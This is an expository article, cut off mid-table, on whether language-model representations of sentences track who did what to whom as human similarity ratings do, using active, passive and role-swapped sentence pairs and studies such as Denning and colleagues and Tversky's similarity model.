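# Comparing human ratings of sentence similarity with the similarity of language model representations

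## What is compared, and the terms needed

"The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger" describe the same event in different grammatical forms. "The panther punched the tiger" has the same words and grammatical form as the first sentence but reverses who punched whom. Researchers use sentences like these to compare people with language models, the programs that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask people how similar two sentences are, compute how similar a model's internal representations of those sentences are, and check whether the two measures agree. These examples come from the preprint *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The published version, *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses a poet quoting a diplomat instead.

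The test itself is short. Pair "the tiger punched the panther" with its passive, and the event stays fixed while the grammar changes. Pair it with "the panther punched the tiger", and the grammar stays fixed while the event turns round. Which pair do people rate as more alike, and which pair does the model represent as more alike? If the active sentence and its passive lie closer together inside the model, then who did what to whom counts for more there than grammatical form and choice of words. If the role-swapped pair lies closer, form and wording count for more. (People and the four models that Denning and colleagues examined came out on opposite sides.)

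Denning and colleagues acknowledge that this test is demanding. A model could encode who punched whom and still fail, because that information must also outweigh grammatical form. They defend this standard by arguing that people use language to convey meaning, with grammar as a means to it, so a good model of human language processing should give meaning more weight.

### Thematic roles

Linguists call the part that a participant plays in an event its thematic role. Rissman and Majid (2019), in *Thematic roles*, a review of the psychological evidence, illustrate the idea with the verb "eat", which relates someone who eats to something that they eat. The eater is the agent, the participant who acts. The food is the patient, the participant acted upon. These labels follow the event, whereas "subject" is a label for a position in the sentence, and the two can come apart:

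| Sentence | Grammatical subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | tiger | panther |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | panther | tiger | panther |
| The panther punched the tiger | panther | panther | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther | tiger | panther | tiger |

A system that always treated the subject as the agent would get both active sentences right and both passives wrong. The subject of an active sentence isn't always the agent, either. Mary is the subject of both "Mary danced" and "Mary stumbled", but *Broadening the Agent Preference Hypothesis Through Experiencers*, a study of how people process event roles, classes her as an agent when she dances and a patient when she stumbles.

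No one has managed to define the roles strictly, and Rissman and Majid take it as settled that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will work. They quote the linguist David Dowty's 1991 complaint that linguists relied on the notion everywhere but agreed on very little about it. Dowty instead treated roles as clusters of typical properties. Agents tend to be sentient, act on purpose and cause things, while patients tend to undergo a change that something else causes. The lack of a strict definition makes little practical difference for a sentence about punching, because the puncher has all the typical properties of an agent. It matters more for sentences about giving, where Denning and colleagues extend "patient" to cover the person who receives something.

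There is also decent evidence that agent and patient are psychological categories and not only linguists' terms. In one experiment that Rissman and Majid review, adults who saw a scene for as little as 37 milliseconds, such as a girl pushing a boy, could say with above-chance accuracy whether the boy was doing the pushing. In another, people were asked only to find a particular person, such as the one in the blue shirt. They responded more slowly when that person's role differed from the role of the target on the previous trial.

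The tiger sentences are reversible, meaning that either animal could plausibly punch the other. The test depends on reversible sentences because a reader needs the grammar to work out who did what, as in "the chef was pushed by the painter". A reader can ignore the grammar of "the ball was kicked by the boy" and still get the event right, because balls do not kick boys. Earlier researchers had found information about thematic roles inside language models, but often with sentences from ordinary text, where plausibility alone frequently identifies the agent.

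### From a sentence to hidden states

In the technical sense, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

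Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Common English words are usually single tokens, but this varies by language. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then passes these lists through a series of layers. Jurafsky and Martin describe each token in a transformer, the most widely used design, as having its own column of layers. At every layer, the network recalculates each token's list using information from other tokens. Components called attention heads set how strongly each token draws on each of the others. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The word "tiger" starts with much the same numbers in any sentence, and the layers then change them according to the rest of the sentence.

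Even a small model produces many of these numbers. GPT-2 Small, one of the four models in the study by Denning and colleagues, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. If each word in "the tiger punched the panther." is one token and the full stop is another, the sentence has six tokens, which gives 72 hidden states and 55,296 numbers. The version of Llama 2 in the same study has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

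Models also differ in which words can affect a token's hidden state. GPT-2 and Llama 2 process text from left to right, so the hidden state of "tiger" in "the tiger punched the panther" can't contain information about the punch or the panther. Only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. In BERT, an older type of model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, any token can draw on all the others. With either type, researchers have to choose a single list of numbers to stand for the sentence, called the sentence representation, before they can compare two sentences. They usually compare these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as arrows in space, point the same way.

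### Word prediction, pretraining and fine-tuning

All of this depends on the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training sets. Jurafsky and Martin explain the main stage of training, pretraining, through a guessing game that Claude Shannon devised around 1950. A player guesses a text piece by piece and learns the right answer after each mistake. In pretraining, the model predicts billions of tokens of text in a similar way, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. For BERT, the hidden word can be anywhere in the sentence, but training works on the same principle. Nobody labels a tiger as an agent during this process, so anything the model has learned about agents and patients, it learned because it helped with prediction.

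Tracking who is acting on whom could help a model guess a missing verb. Denning and colleagues point out that in a restaurant story, a waiter is likely to have "served" a patron, and a patron to have "tipped" a waiter.

Pretraining produces a base model. The models most people use have had further training, called fine-tuning. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it learns to favour the responses that human judges or another model preferred. Developers then train many models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

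Denning and colleagues deliberately used models without any such fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether word prediction is enough for thematic roles to shape a model's representations, and training on human preferences about responses would have added a different kind of information. Developers can also train a model to label agents and patients by using correctly labeled sentences, but success at that task would not show what prediction alone achieves. The results therefore do not necessarily apply to current chatbots, which have had much more training of other kinds and are often far larger. The largest of the four models had 8 billion parameters, while the largest models now have trillions.

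A sentence-embedding model, which developers often build from a pretrained language model, turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. This makes it useful for searching documents. Developers typically train it on pairs of sentences already known to be related or unrelated, adjusting the weights to pull the related ones together and push the others apart. If such a model places "the tiger punched the panther" nearer to "the panther punched the tiger" than to "the panther was punched by the tiger", it has failed at the task it was trained for. The same result doesn't mean that a general language model has failed at its task, because next-word prediction doesn't directly require similar sentences to lie near each other, and any such closeness is a by-product of the training.

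### Spearman correlation

Researchers comparing only two kinds of sentence pair can check which kind is more similar. When there are many pairs of many kinds, they need a number for how well the model's similarities follow the human ratings. A common choice is the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs. The figures below are invented, and each sentence is paired with "the tiger punched the panther".

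| Second sentence | Human rating, 1–100 | Human rank | Model similarity | Model rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panther was punched by the tiger | 90 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| The tiger hit the leopard | 70 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |
| The panther punched the tiger | 50 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 4 |
| The train left early | 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to S = 6. When there are no ties, the correlation for n items is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Identical orders would give 1 and exactly opposite orders would give −1. The formula uses only ranks, so it does not matter that people used a scale up to 100 while the model's similarities only go up to 1. For the same reason, changing the model's 0.95 to 0.81 would not change the result.

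The example also shows that the correlation depends heavily on the choice of sentences. If the train pair is removed, which any reasonable measure would rank last, the correlation over the remaining three pairs falls to −0.5. A model can therefore get a respectable positive score by separating related sentences from unrelated ones, even if it ranks the closely matched ones in the wrong order.

Denning and colleagues compare the kinds of sentence pair within the human ratings, and separately within each model. They do not calculate a correlation between people and models, because a rating is a response to an explicit question and a cosine between hidden states is not.

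### Why not ask the model?

Denning and colleagues give several reasons for examining a model's internal representations rather than asking a chatbot who punched whom in the sentence. To answer a question about agents, a model must handle the question and the word "agent" as well as the sentence, so it may answer wrongly even if it represents the sentence correctly. A right answer may come from a memorised template or some other shallow pattern. And if the answers change with the wording of the prompt, it is hard to tell whether the prompt is bad or the model is unreliable.

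Hidden states also matter because many studies use them as stand-ins for human sentence representations when predicting brain activity or behaviour. If hidden states reflect thematic roles only weakly, whatever they predict in the human data probably has little to do with who did what to whom, however well the model answers questions.

It is still open to dispute whether distances between hidden states are better evidence of understanding than a correct answer. Denning and colleagues concede that the comparison is also uneven, because it uses the model's internal representations but only the participants' slider ratings of sentence pairs. Measuring the participants' internal representations would have required brain imaging.

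## What people judge when they rate two sentences as similar

A similarity rating is a number a person gives for how alike two sentences are. In the experiment by Denning and colleagues, participants moved a slider between 1, for completely different, and 100, for identical. The ends of the scale are clear, but the meaning of a 60 is less clear, because two sentences can be alike in wording, topic, grammatical form or the event they describe, and the slider records only one number.

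Similarity is easy to confuse with relatedness. "The surgeon washed her hands" and "the patient lay on the operating table" are closely related because they belong to the same scene, but they describe quite different things. Paraphrase is stricter than similarity. "The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger" are paraphrases, while "the tiger punched the panther" and "the tiger kicked the panther" are merely similar. Entailment can hold in only one direction. If "the tiger punched the panther on the nose" is true, "the tiger punched the panther" must also be true, so the first entails the second. The second does not entail the first, because the punch could have landed elsewhere.

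The role-swapped sentences "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger" are closely related, but they are not paraphrases and neither entails the other. Their similarity is harder to judge. Researchers haven't always distinguished similarity from relatedness. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) describe the standard task as collecting judgments of "semantic relatedness or similarity" and note that the instructions vary between datasets. A rater who is judging relatedness has good reason to score a role-swapped pair near the top of the scale.

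### Similar in what respect?

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, explain his objection with an example. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, a listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are avid chess players. Once she has said that, calling them similar adds no information. Any two things also share arbitrarily many properties unless something restricts which properties count.

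Goodman's argument doesn't predict how people will rate a role-swapped pair unless we specify the respect in which they are comparing the sentences. The two tiger sentences use the same words but reverse who got hurt. A rater who answers 50 may be compromising between the shared words and the reversed roles. An average of 50 may also come from half the raters answering 95 and the other half answering 5, so the average alone doesn't show that anyone found the pair moderately similar.

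One remedy is to tell raters in which respect to compare the sentences. Medin and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment by Lawrence Barsalou, in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike in the context of pets than with no context. A researcher could likewise ask how similar two events are, without mentioning sentences. But then the ratings would no longer show whether people put meaning ahead of wording without being told to.

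Medin and colleagues take Goodman's point seriously but don't give up on similarity. Most judgments of similarity draw on several properties at once, and how people combine them needs explaining even after someone has listed the properties. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, had proposed a formula for this. Each thing is a set of features, and the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

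Here A ∩ B is the set of features that the two things share, A − B the features that only a has, and B − A the features that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that can change with the task. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it.

We can apply the formula to the tiger sentences by sorting their features into content words, role assignments and grammatical form, with salience c, r and g respectively. If changing the roles or the form replaces those features with equally salient ones, the other two sentences compare with "the tiger punched the panther" as follows.

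| Second sentence | Shared | Different | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panther was punched by the tiger | words, roles | form | θ(c + r) − (α + β)g |
| The panther punched the tiger | words, form | roles | θ(c + g) − (α + β)r |

Subtracting the second similarity from the first gives (θ + α + β)(r − g). The passive is therefore more similar whenever r is greater than g, whatever the weights. On Tversky's account, people rate the passive higher than the role-swapped sentence if they find the roles more salient than the grammatical form, and lower if they find the form more salient.

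The formula doesn't fix r or g, and salience depends on what else people are shown. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Poland made people think of political systems, because Poland and Hungary were then communist, while Norway made them think of geography. Similarly, a participant who sees one role-swapped pair after another will soon notice that the roles vary, and r will rise.

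Tversky also found that the order of comparison matters. Two groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the question asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one. For example, North Korea was rated more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky argued that people focus on whichever thing the question mentions first, so that thing's distinctive features lower the rating more (α is larger than β). Asking how similar two things are *to each other* should remove the effect.

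A role-swapped pair should show little of this asymmetry, because the two sentences have the same words and form and neither is more prominent. An active sentence and its passive are less evenly matched if readers treat the active as the normal form. Asymmetry matters when comparing ratings with a model, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Tversky thought symmetry held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in many others, so the problem is probably small here.

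### Matching parts by the role they play

Medin and colleagues argue that comparing two things partly creates their features, whereas in Tversky's account the features exist before the comparison starts. In an example they borrow, several aunts look at a newborn nephew, and each sees a different ancestor's features in his face. When readers compare "the tiger punched the panther" with "the panther punched the tiger", the most obvious feature is who threw the punch, since the sentences differ in nothing else. When they compare it with "the tiger hugged the panther", they may hardly think about roles. If Medin and colleagues are right, swapping the roles in a sentence pair draws attention to who did what, which should lower the pair's similarity rating.

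They also point out that counting shared features is harder than it looks. Suppose one person wears a black and white striped shirt with red and green checkered trousers, and another wears a black and white checkered shirt with red and green striped trousers. Pairing shirt with shirt and trousers with trousers matches the colours but not the patterns, while pairing the garments by pattern matches the patterns but not the colours. Counting both sets of matches would mean pairing each garment with two others.

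The tiger sentences pose the same problem. A reader can match the two tigers, which have different roles, or the two punchers, which are different animals. Medin and colleagues propose that people look for a one-to-one matching that keeps the relations between the parts consistent, a process called structural alignment. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, hold that the same process underlies analogy. When someone compares an atom to the solar system, the electrons correspond to the planets because both revolve around something more massive, even though they look nothing alike.

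Structural alignment therefore predicts a high rating for the active and passive pair, where the same animal fills each role. Both sentences in the role-swapped pair also describe one animal punching another, but "tiger" and "panther" have switched roles, so they don't count as full matches. A reader who matches words will rate this pair higher than one who matches roles. Age affects which kind of match people notice. Medin and colleagues report that a typical five-year-old says a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back later.

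### Scales, instructions and raters

Researchers limit this freedom in several ways. The 2016 Semantic Textual Similarity task, one of a series of competitions for language-processing systems, used a scale from 0 for completely dissimilar to 5 for semantically equivalent. Leung, Wein and Schneider (2022) give examples from the task in *Semantic Similarity as a Window into Vector- and Graph-Based Metrics*. Two sentences about a bird bathing in a sink received a 5, although one of them used the words "birdie" and "water basin". A sentence about John going horse riding at dawn and one about the beauty of sunrise received a 0.

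A more surprising pair among their examples is "What is the difference between a stock and a bond?" and "What is the difference between a mode and a scale?", which also received a 0 although the questions have the same structure and nearly all the same words. The score makes sense if the raters took the scale to be about subject matter and ignored the shared wording, but it would be absurd if they counted every kind of similarity. A slider that runs from "completely different" to "identical" does less to discourage raters from considering wording, so a 0 on one scale and a 1 on the other don't necessarily express the same judgment.

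The number of raters per pair varies widely between datasets. According to Fodor and colleagues, the benchmark drawn from the Semantic Textual Similarity tasks has 8,628 pairs with five raters each, and SICK has 10,000 pairs with ten raters each. A much smaller set of 131 pairs has 64 raters each, and the dataset that Fodor and colleagues built has 20 per pair. Averages from more raters are more precise. If individual ratings of a pair typically fall about 20 points from their average on a 100-point scale, the average of five raters has a standard error of about 9 points, and the average of 20 has one of about 4.5. Five raters are enough to distinguish a paraphrase from an unrelated sentence, but may be too few to show which of two closely matched pairs is more similar.

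Adding more raters doesn't fix an unclear sentence pair. The large benchmarks take many of their sentences from headlines, captions and forum posts, and Fodor and colleagues found fragments such as "How do you do that?" among them. A rater has to guess what "that" refers to before judging similarity.

Fillers are extra pairs that hide the purpose of an experiment from participants. In the study by Denning and colleagues, each participant judged only one pair of each of the four kinds, mixed with five fillers that common sense was enough to rate, such as "the boy baked a cake" and "the girl devoured the sandwich". This design was meant to keep participants from noticing the pattern and inventing a strategy for it, which was a sensible precaution given Tversky's result with Austria. Attention checks are pairs with an obvious answer, used to identify people who are clicking at random. Fodor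 and colleagues put ten of them among their 2,800 pairs.

People also use scales differently. One rater might give three pairs 80, 85 and 90, and another might give the same pairs 20, 50 and 80. To remove such differences, Denning and colleagues standardised each participant's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, which would turn both sets of ratings into −1, 0 and 1. This assumes that the two raters meant the same thing, and it would erase a real disagreement if the first rater thought all three pairs were nearly alike. With so few ratings from each person, the average and standard deviation are also rough estimates.

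Researchers often check how consistent the average ratings are by calculating split-half reliability. They divide the raters at random into two groups, average the ratings within each group, and correlate the two sets of averages over all the pairs. Because each group has only half the raters, a standard correction turns a correlation of r into 2r/(1 + r), so 0.80 becomes 0.89. Reliability matters when judging models because a model can hardly be expected to match the ratings much better than another group of people would. Easy pairs can raise the correlation, so a dataset can have high reliability overall even if its raters disagree about the role-swapped pairs.

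Medin and colleagues describe agreement between people's similarity ratings as fairly good, though perhaps lower than one might expect. They also report a sceptic's explanation that ratings agree because experimenters and participants share the same assumptions about which features matter. Agreement would then show that the two sides understood each other, but not that similarity is a single well-defined quantity.

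### Arranging sentences by similarity

Rating every pair gets slow as a set grows, because n sentences make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,128 pairs for 48 sentences. Arana, Hagoort and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning*, sped this up by asking people to drag sentences around a circular area on a screen and put similar ones close together, so that each placement expressed several judgments at once. Each display held three to ten sentences, and a program chose later displays to cover the pairs with the least evidence so far. The task lasted up to an hour.

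The 48 German sentences all described one person acting on another, as in "This morning the paramedic praised the electrician". The people worked in medicine, manual labour, sport or music. The verbs described either friendly communication, such as praising and comforting, or hostile physical contact, such as pushing and hitting. Half of the 200 participants arranged only the nouns. The other half arranged the sentences, and 86 of them completed enough trials to be included. Arana and colleagues told this group to arrange the sentences by how similar the events were and to pay attention to all the words. They also broke the lines so that the verb never stood alone.

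People who saw only the nouns grouped them by profession, but those who saw the sentences grouped them mostly by verb. A model that recorded only whether two sentences had the same kind of verb correlated at 0.86 with the average arrangement.

Arana and colleagues looked for an effect of roles by comparing pairs of sentences that shared a profession in the same role with pairs that shared one in different roles. For example, a sentence in which a medic acts on a manual worker can be paired with one in which a manual worker acts on another manual worker, so that a manual worker is acted on in both. It can also be paired with one in which an athlete acts on a medic, so that the medic acts in one sentence and is acted on in the other. If roles matter, the sentences in the first pair should be closer to each other than those in the second. The original data showed no detectable difference (p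 = 0.46).

They then used a statistical method called non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each person's arrangement as a weighted sum of a few patterns that many people share. Five patterns accounted for more than 95% of the variation. The first reflected the kind of verb, the second the exact verb, and the third the time expression at the start of the sentence. The fourth reflected the professions of the agent and patient, and the fifth had no clear interpretation. Most participants gave the most weight to the kind of verb but also used other patterns, so they did not all mean the same thing by "similar". Within the fourth pattern, sentences that shared a profession in the same role were slightly closer together (a difference of 0.06, p = 0.039 in a one-sided test).

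This is weak evidence that roles affected the judgments. The fourth pattern stood out because it resembled models that already took account of role, so a role effect within it is not very surprising. In the example above, the sentence with matching roles also contains the shared profession twice, which could make it seem closer regardless of roles. The paper is also inconsistent about which role counted for more. Arana and colleagues conclude that the patient did, but the correlations they report for the fourth pattern are 0.57 for the agent and 0.37 for the patient.

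Arana and colleagues suggest that the verb dominated because verbs may matter more in general. A verb determines what kind of event a sentence describes. But their verbs also differed in whether the act was kind or hostile, and fell into only two groups, while the nouns fell into four. Given Tversky's work on context, we would expect people to rely on such an easy division. Arana and colleagues reply that the time expressions also fell into two groups, today and yesterday, and had much less effect. This only partly answers the objection, because most people would care more about whether a carpenter was comforted or beaten up than about which day it happened.

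A comparison with Denning and colleagues suggests that the effect of roles on people's ratings depends on how much the verb varies. The effect is large when the verb stays the same or changes only to a near-synonym, as a later section describes in detail. It almost disappears when the verb varies between praise and assault. People therefore don't seem to give roles a fixed weight that a model could match. A verb like "punch" should also test roles better than "greet". Arana and colleagues point out that swapping the roles in "John greeted Mary" may change the meaning less than usual, because people who greet each other often both do the greeting.

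Arana and colleagues also computed similarities for the same sentences from three models: German versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and a multilingual SBERT, a sentence-embedding model based on BERT. BERT's similarities were the closest to the human arrangements and SBERT's the furthest, even though SBERT was the only one of the three trained specifically to judge sentence similarity. None of the models gave the verb as much weight as people did, so a poor match with these human data may have little to do with agents and patients.

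### Do raters work out who did what to whom?

All of this assumes that the raters understood the sentences. Denning and colleagues think people can identify the chef and the painter in "the chef was pushed by the painter" if they stop to consider it. But they say it is unclear how automatically and accurately people do so from grammar alone, and they collected ratings partly to find out.

Readers do make mistakes about who did what in harder sentences. In "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team", someone tossed the ball to the player, but most readers first assume that the player tossed it. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects* (Irwin, Wilson and Marantz, 2023) describes a 2017 experiment in which Christianson and colleagues asked people questions such as "Did the player toss the ball?" Fewer than 25% of the answers were correct. Making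 the passive explicit, as in "the player who was tossed the ball", raised accuracy only to about 60%, when guessing would have given 50%.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to passives in general, because this one is inside another clause and involves giving something to someone, which makes it much harder than "the panther was punched by the tiger". The result also depends on how the researchers ask. Irwin and colleagues gave the same kinds of sentence to 74 people, who typed their answers after the sentence had left the screen. When the passive was explicit, they correctly said what had happened to a person like the player 86% of the time. But people can evidently get part of an event right and still answer wrongly about the rest. With the original garden-path sentences, they correctly named who had done the main action 91% of the time, but correctly said what that person had done only 32% of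 the time.

Such errors can shrink the difference in similarity ratings between the two pairs, but they can't reverse it. Suppose careful readers rate the active and passive pair 90 and the role-swapped pair 50. If one reader in five gets the passive backwards and so rates the first pair 50 as well, that pair's average falls to 82. Even if everyone misread the passive, the two pairs would only tie. Readers who skim and notice only the words could distort the ratings more, because they might rate the role-swapped pair 100. But if they still rated the active and passive pair 90, more than 80% of the raters would have to skim before the role-swapped pair came out ahead. The participants in the study by Denning and colleagues rated the active and passive pair clearly higher, which is hard to explain unless many of them had worked out the roles.

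The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a small gap could mean that raters thought the roles unimportant or that some of them misread the sentences. Asking the same raters afterwards who punched whom would help to separate these explanations. Researchers don't need ratings to identify the roles, because it is clear from the grammar that the tiger threw the punch. The ratings measure how much the roles mattered to the raters, so a model could identify every agent correctly and still differ from the ratings.

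## Sentence pairs that separate shared words from shared meaning

People who describe the same event tend to choose the same words. Two reports of one football match will both mention the goalkeeper, while a report on malaria is unlikely to. A model that registers only which words a sentence contains will therefore agree with human similarity ratings much of the time, even if it doesn't represent who did what to whom. Lexical overlap is a confound because it rises and falls with similarity of meaning, so agreement with the ratings can't show which of the two the model's representations reflect.

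### How far word content goes

Fodor and colleagues measured how well word content alone can match human ratings. Their simplest model, a word-average baseline, averages fixed vectors for the words in a sentence, leaving out very common words such as "the" and "by". Word order therefore doesn't affect the result. They calculated the Spearman correlation between human ratings and the similarities from this baseline, and between human ratings and the similarities from several neural networks, including OpenAI's commercial embeddings.

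| Dataset | Word average | InferSent | ERNIE, final layer | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS benchmark, test set | 0.689 | 0.661 | 0.549 | 0.835 |
| SICK | 0.597 | 0.663 | 0.597 | 0.805 |
| The set of 131 pairs | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.960 |

OpenAI's embeddings are clearly better, but the baseline, which averages word vectors, achieves most of their score. On the STS benchmark it beats InferSent, a network that processes words in order, and ERNIE, a general-purpose transformer. Discarding word order doesn't guarantee a good score, since multiplying the word vectors together also discards it and scores only 0.169 on the same benchmark. The average does well because it preserves roughly what a sentence is about, which is mostly what separates high ratings from low ones in these datasets.

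A correlation of 0.835 therefore doesn't show how well a model represents sentence structure. The lead of 0.146 over the baseline could come from grammar, but it could also come from handling single words better, for instance by giving "hot" different representations in "hot summer" and "hot topic", which fixed word vectors can't do.

The baseline cannot distinguish the tiger sentences. Without "the", "was" and "by", they all reduce to "tiger", "punched" and "panther", so every pair has a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Keeping the common words makes the baseline worse, because it then always rates "the panther punched the tiger" as closer to the original than the passive, regardless of meaning. Suppose for simplicity that every word vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. "The tiger punched the panther" contains "the" twice and three other words once each, so the squared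 length of its summed vector is 4 + 3 = 7. The passive adds "was" and "by", which makes 9. The dot product of the two sums is 7, so their cosine is 7/√(7 × 9), or about 0.88. The role-swapped sentence contains the same words as the original, so it still gets 1.

### Five kinds of controlled pair

A controlled pair keeps some properties of a sentence fixed while others change. The table gives an example of each of five kinds, with the pair's overlap. Overlap here means the number of distinct words that occur in both sentences divided by the number that occur in either.

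| Kind | Example | Overlap | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active and passive | The lawyer saved the author / The author was saved by the lawyer | 0.67 | Event, roles, content words |
| Role swap | The professor asked the student for help / The student asked the professor for help | 1.00 | Every word, length, grammatical form |
| Paraphrase with few shared words | The snake bites the tiger / A tiger is being bitten by a serpent | 0.10 | Event, roles |
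| Added modifiers | The tiger punched the panther / The old tiger punched the panther near the river at night | 0.44 | Core event |
| Implicit negation | The guard locked the gate / The guard unlocked the gate | 0.60 | Participants, roles, most words |

The lawyer pair comes from Denning and colleagues, and the professor pair from Fodor and colleagues. The snake pair comes from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), a test of embedding models.

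A passive sentence describes the same event as its active version, but it reverses the order of the nouns and adds "was" and "by", which makes it two words longer. With some verbs the verb form also changes, as when "ate" becomes "eaten". If a model's representations of the two sentences are far apart, any of these differences could be the reason.

A role swap is a much cleaner comparison because the two sentences have the same words and the same length, so any difference between their representations must come from word order. But a model could encode that "professor" comes before "student" without encoding their thematic roles, in this case that the professor is the one asking. Researchers therefore also need the passive, which reverses the order of the two nouns but keeps their roles.

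Comparing "the tiger punched the panther" with two passives, "the panther was punched by the tiger" and "the tiger was punched by the panther", evens out the extra words. Both passives have an overlap of 0.67 with the active sentence. Noun order is still a problem, because the passive with the wrong roles mentions the tiger first, as the active sentence does. The pair "it was the tiger that punched the panther" and "it was the tiger that the panther punched" avoids both problems, since the two sentences have the same words and noun order but opposite roles. However, the construction is unusual, and readers are more likely to misunderstand it.

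Some swaps change much more than the participants' roles. Fodor and colleagues pair "The firm paid for the project with the new government" with "The new government projected increased pay for the firm". The noun "project" becomes the verb "projected", the verb "paid" becomes the noun "pay", and the sentences describe quite different events. If people give such a pair a low rating, it's hard to say how much of the drop comes from exchanging the participants.

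Paraphrases with few shared words test the opposite ability, recognising the same event in new wording. They are a weaker control than an overlap of 0.10 suggests, because "snake" and "serpent" have similar vectors. Averaging the word vectors can therefore give the pair a fairly high similarity score without any information about who bit whom. Grammar also tends to change with the wording, as in the snake pair.

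Adding modifiers to one sentence in a pair lowers the word overlap without changing the core event. But the longer sentence contains more information, so the two are not paraphrases, and nobody can say in advance how similar they should be. If one sentence describes a punch and the other adds that it was thrown near a river at night, a rater may reasonably take off a few points for each new detail. If a model averages over tokens to represent a sentence, every added word will also shift the representation, however unimportant the word is.

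Sentence pairs with implicit negation describe opposite situations without using "not". Fodor and colleagues left "not" out of their dataset because vector-based models have particular difficulty with it. In the pair about locking and unlocking a gate, only one word differs, so a model can tell the sentences apart without working out how their words fit together. It is also unclear how similar people should rate the two sentences, because locking and unlocking a gate are opposites but are far more alike than locking a gate and baking a cake.

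Because each kind of pair has its own gaps, many tests combine two kinds into a triplet: a sentence, a paraphrase with different wording, and a distractor with nearly the same wording but a different meaning. The model gets the triplet right if it represents the sentence as closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor. Word overlap favors the distractor, which makes the test harder than one where the paraphrase and distractor overlap equally with the sentence.

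### Reversed phrases and exchanged nouns

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, controlled for shared words in a collection of two-word phrases. The full collection has 3,345 pairs, which people rated for similarity from 0 to 1. They gave "average person" and "ordinary citizen" 0.724, and "average person" and "country" 0.255. Yu and Ettinger selected the 410 pairs in which the second phrase is the first one reversed. Ratings for these pairs range from 0.382 for "law school" and "school law" to 0.812 for "adult female" and "female adult". Averaging word vectors would give all 410 pairs a similarity of 1.

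They computed cosine similarities at every layer of five models, BERT and similar later ones, and correlated them with the ratings. On the full collection the correlations were high, especially when the phrase vector was an average over its tokens. On the reversed pairs the correlations fell sharply, often to about zero, and averaging lost its advantage. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the vector for a special token that stands for the whole input correlated comparatively well with the ratings in the later layers, so it held some information about how the words combined.

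Placing the phrases inside full sentences helped somewhat. XLM-RoBERTa went from no correlation on the reversed pairs to the highest that Yu and Ettinger observed. They took Wikipedia sentences that contained the original phrase and replaced it with the reversed one. "School law" often sounds wrong where "law school" belongs, which may have helped the models tell the phrases apart.

A second test used a small classifier to decide whether two phrases were paraphrases. In the controlled version, the phrases in every pair shared exactly half their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" is a paraphrase of "telecommunications infrastructure" but not of "data infrastructure", though it shares one word with each. Performance dropped here too, so cosine similarity, a crude way to compare vectors, wasn't the only problem.

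The drop in correlation to zero on reversed pairs probably overstates the problem a little, because removing the easy pairs lowers the correlation even for a good model. Reversed phrases have no agent or patient, so the result is about how models combine words in general.

*Representation biases in sentence transformers* (Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) came closer to testing thematic roles. Sentence transformers are sentence-embedding models built from BERT and its relatives. Nikolaev and Padó generated 672 sentences such as "The cat quickly chases the dog" from a template and computed the cosine similarity of all 225,456 pairs. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each shared property adds to the similarity. The weights below are in standard deviations of the cosine, and the two noun rows are relative to pairs with no nouns in common.

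| What the two sentences share | MPNet sentence transformer | DistilRoBERTa sentence transformer | Ordinary BERT, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same roles | 2.98 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| Same nouns, roles swapped | 2.85 | 2.98 | 1.39 |
| Same verb | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Same adverb | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

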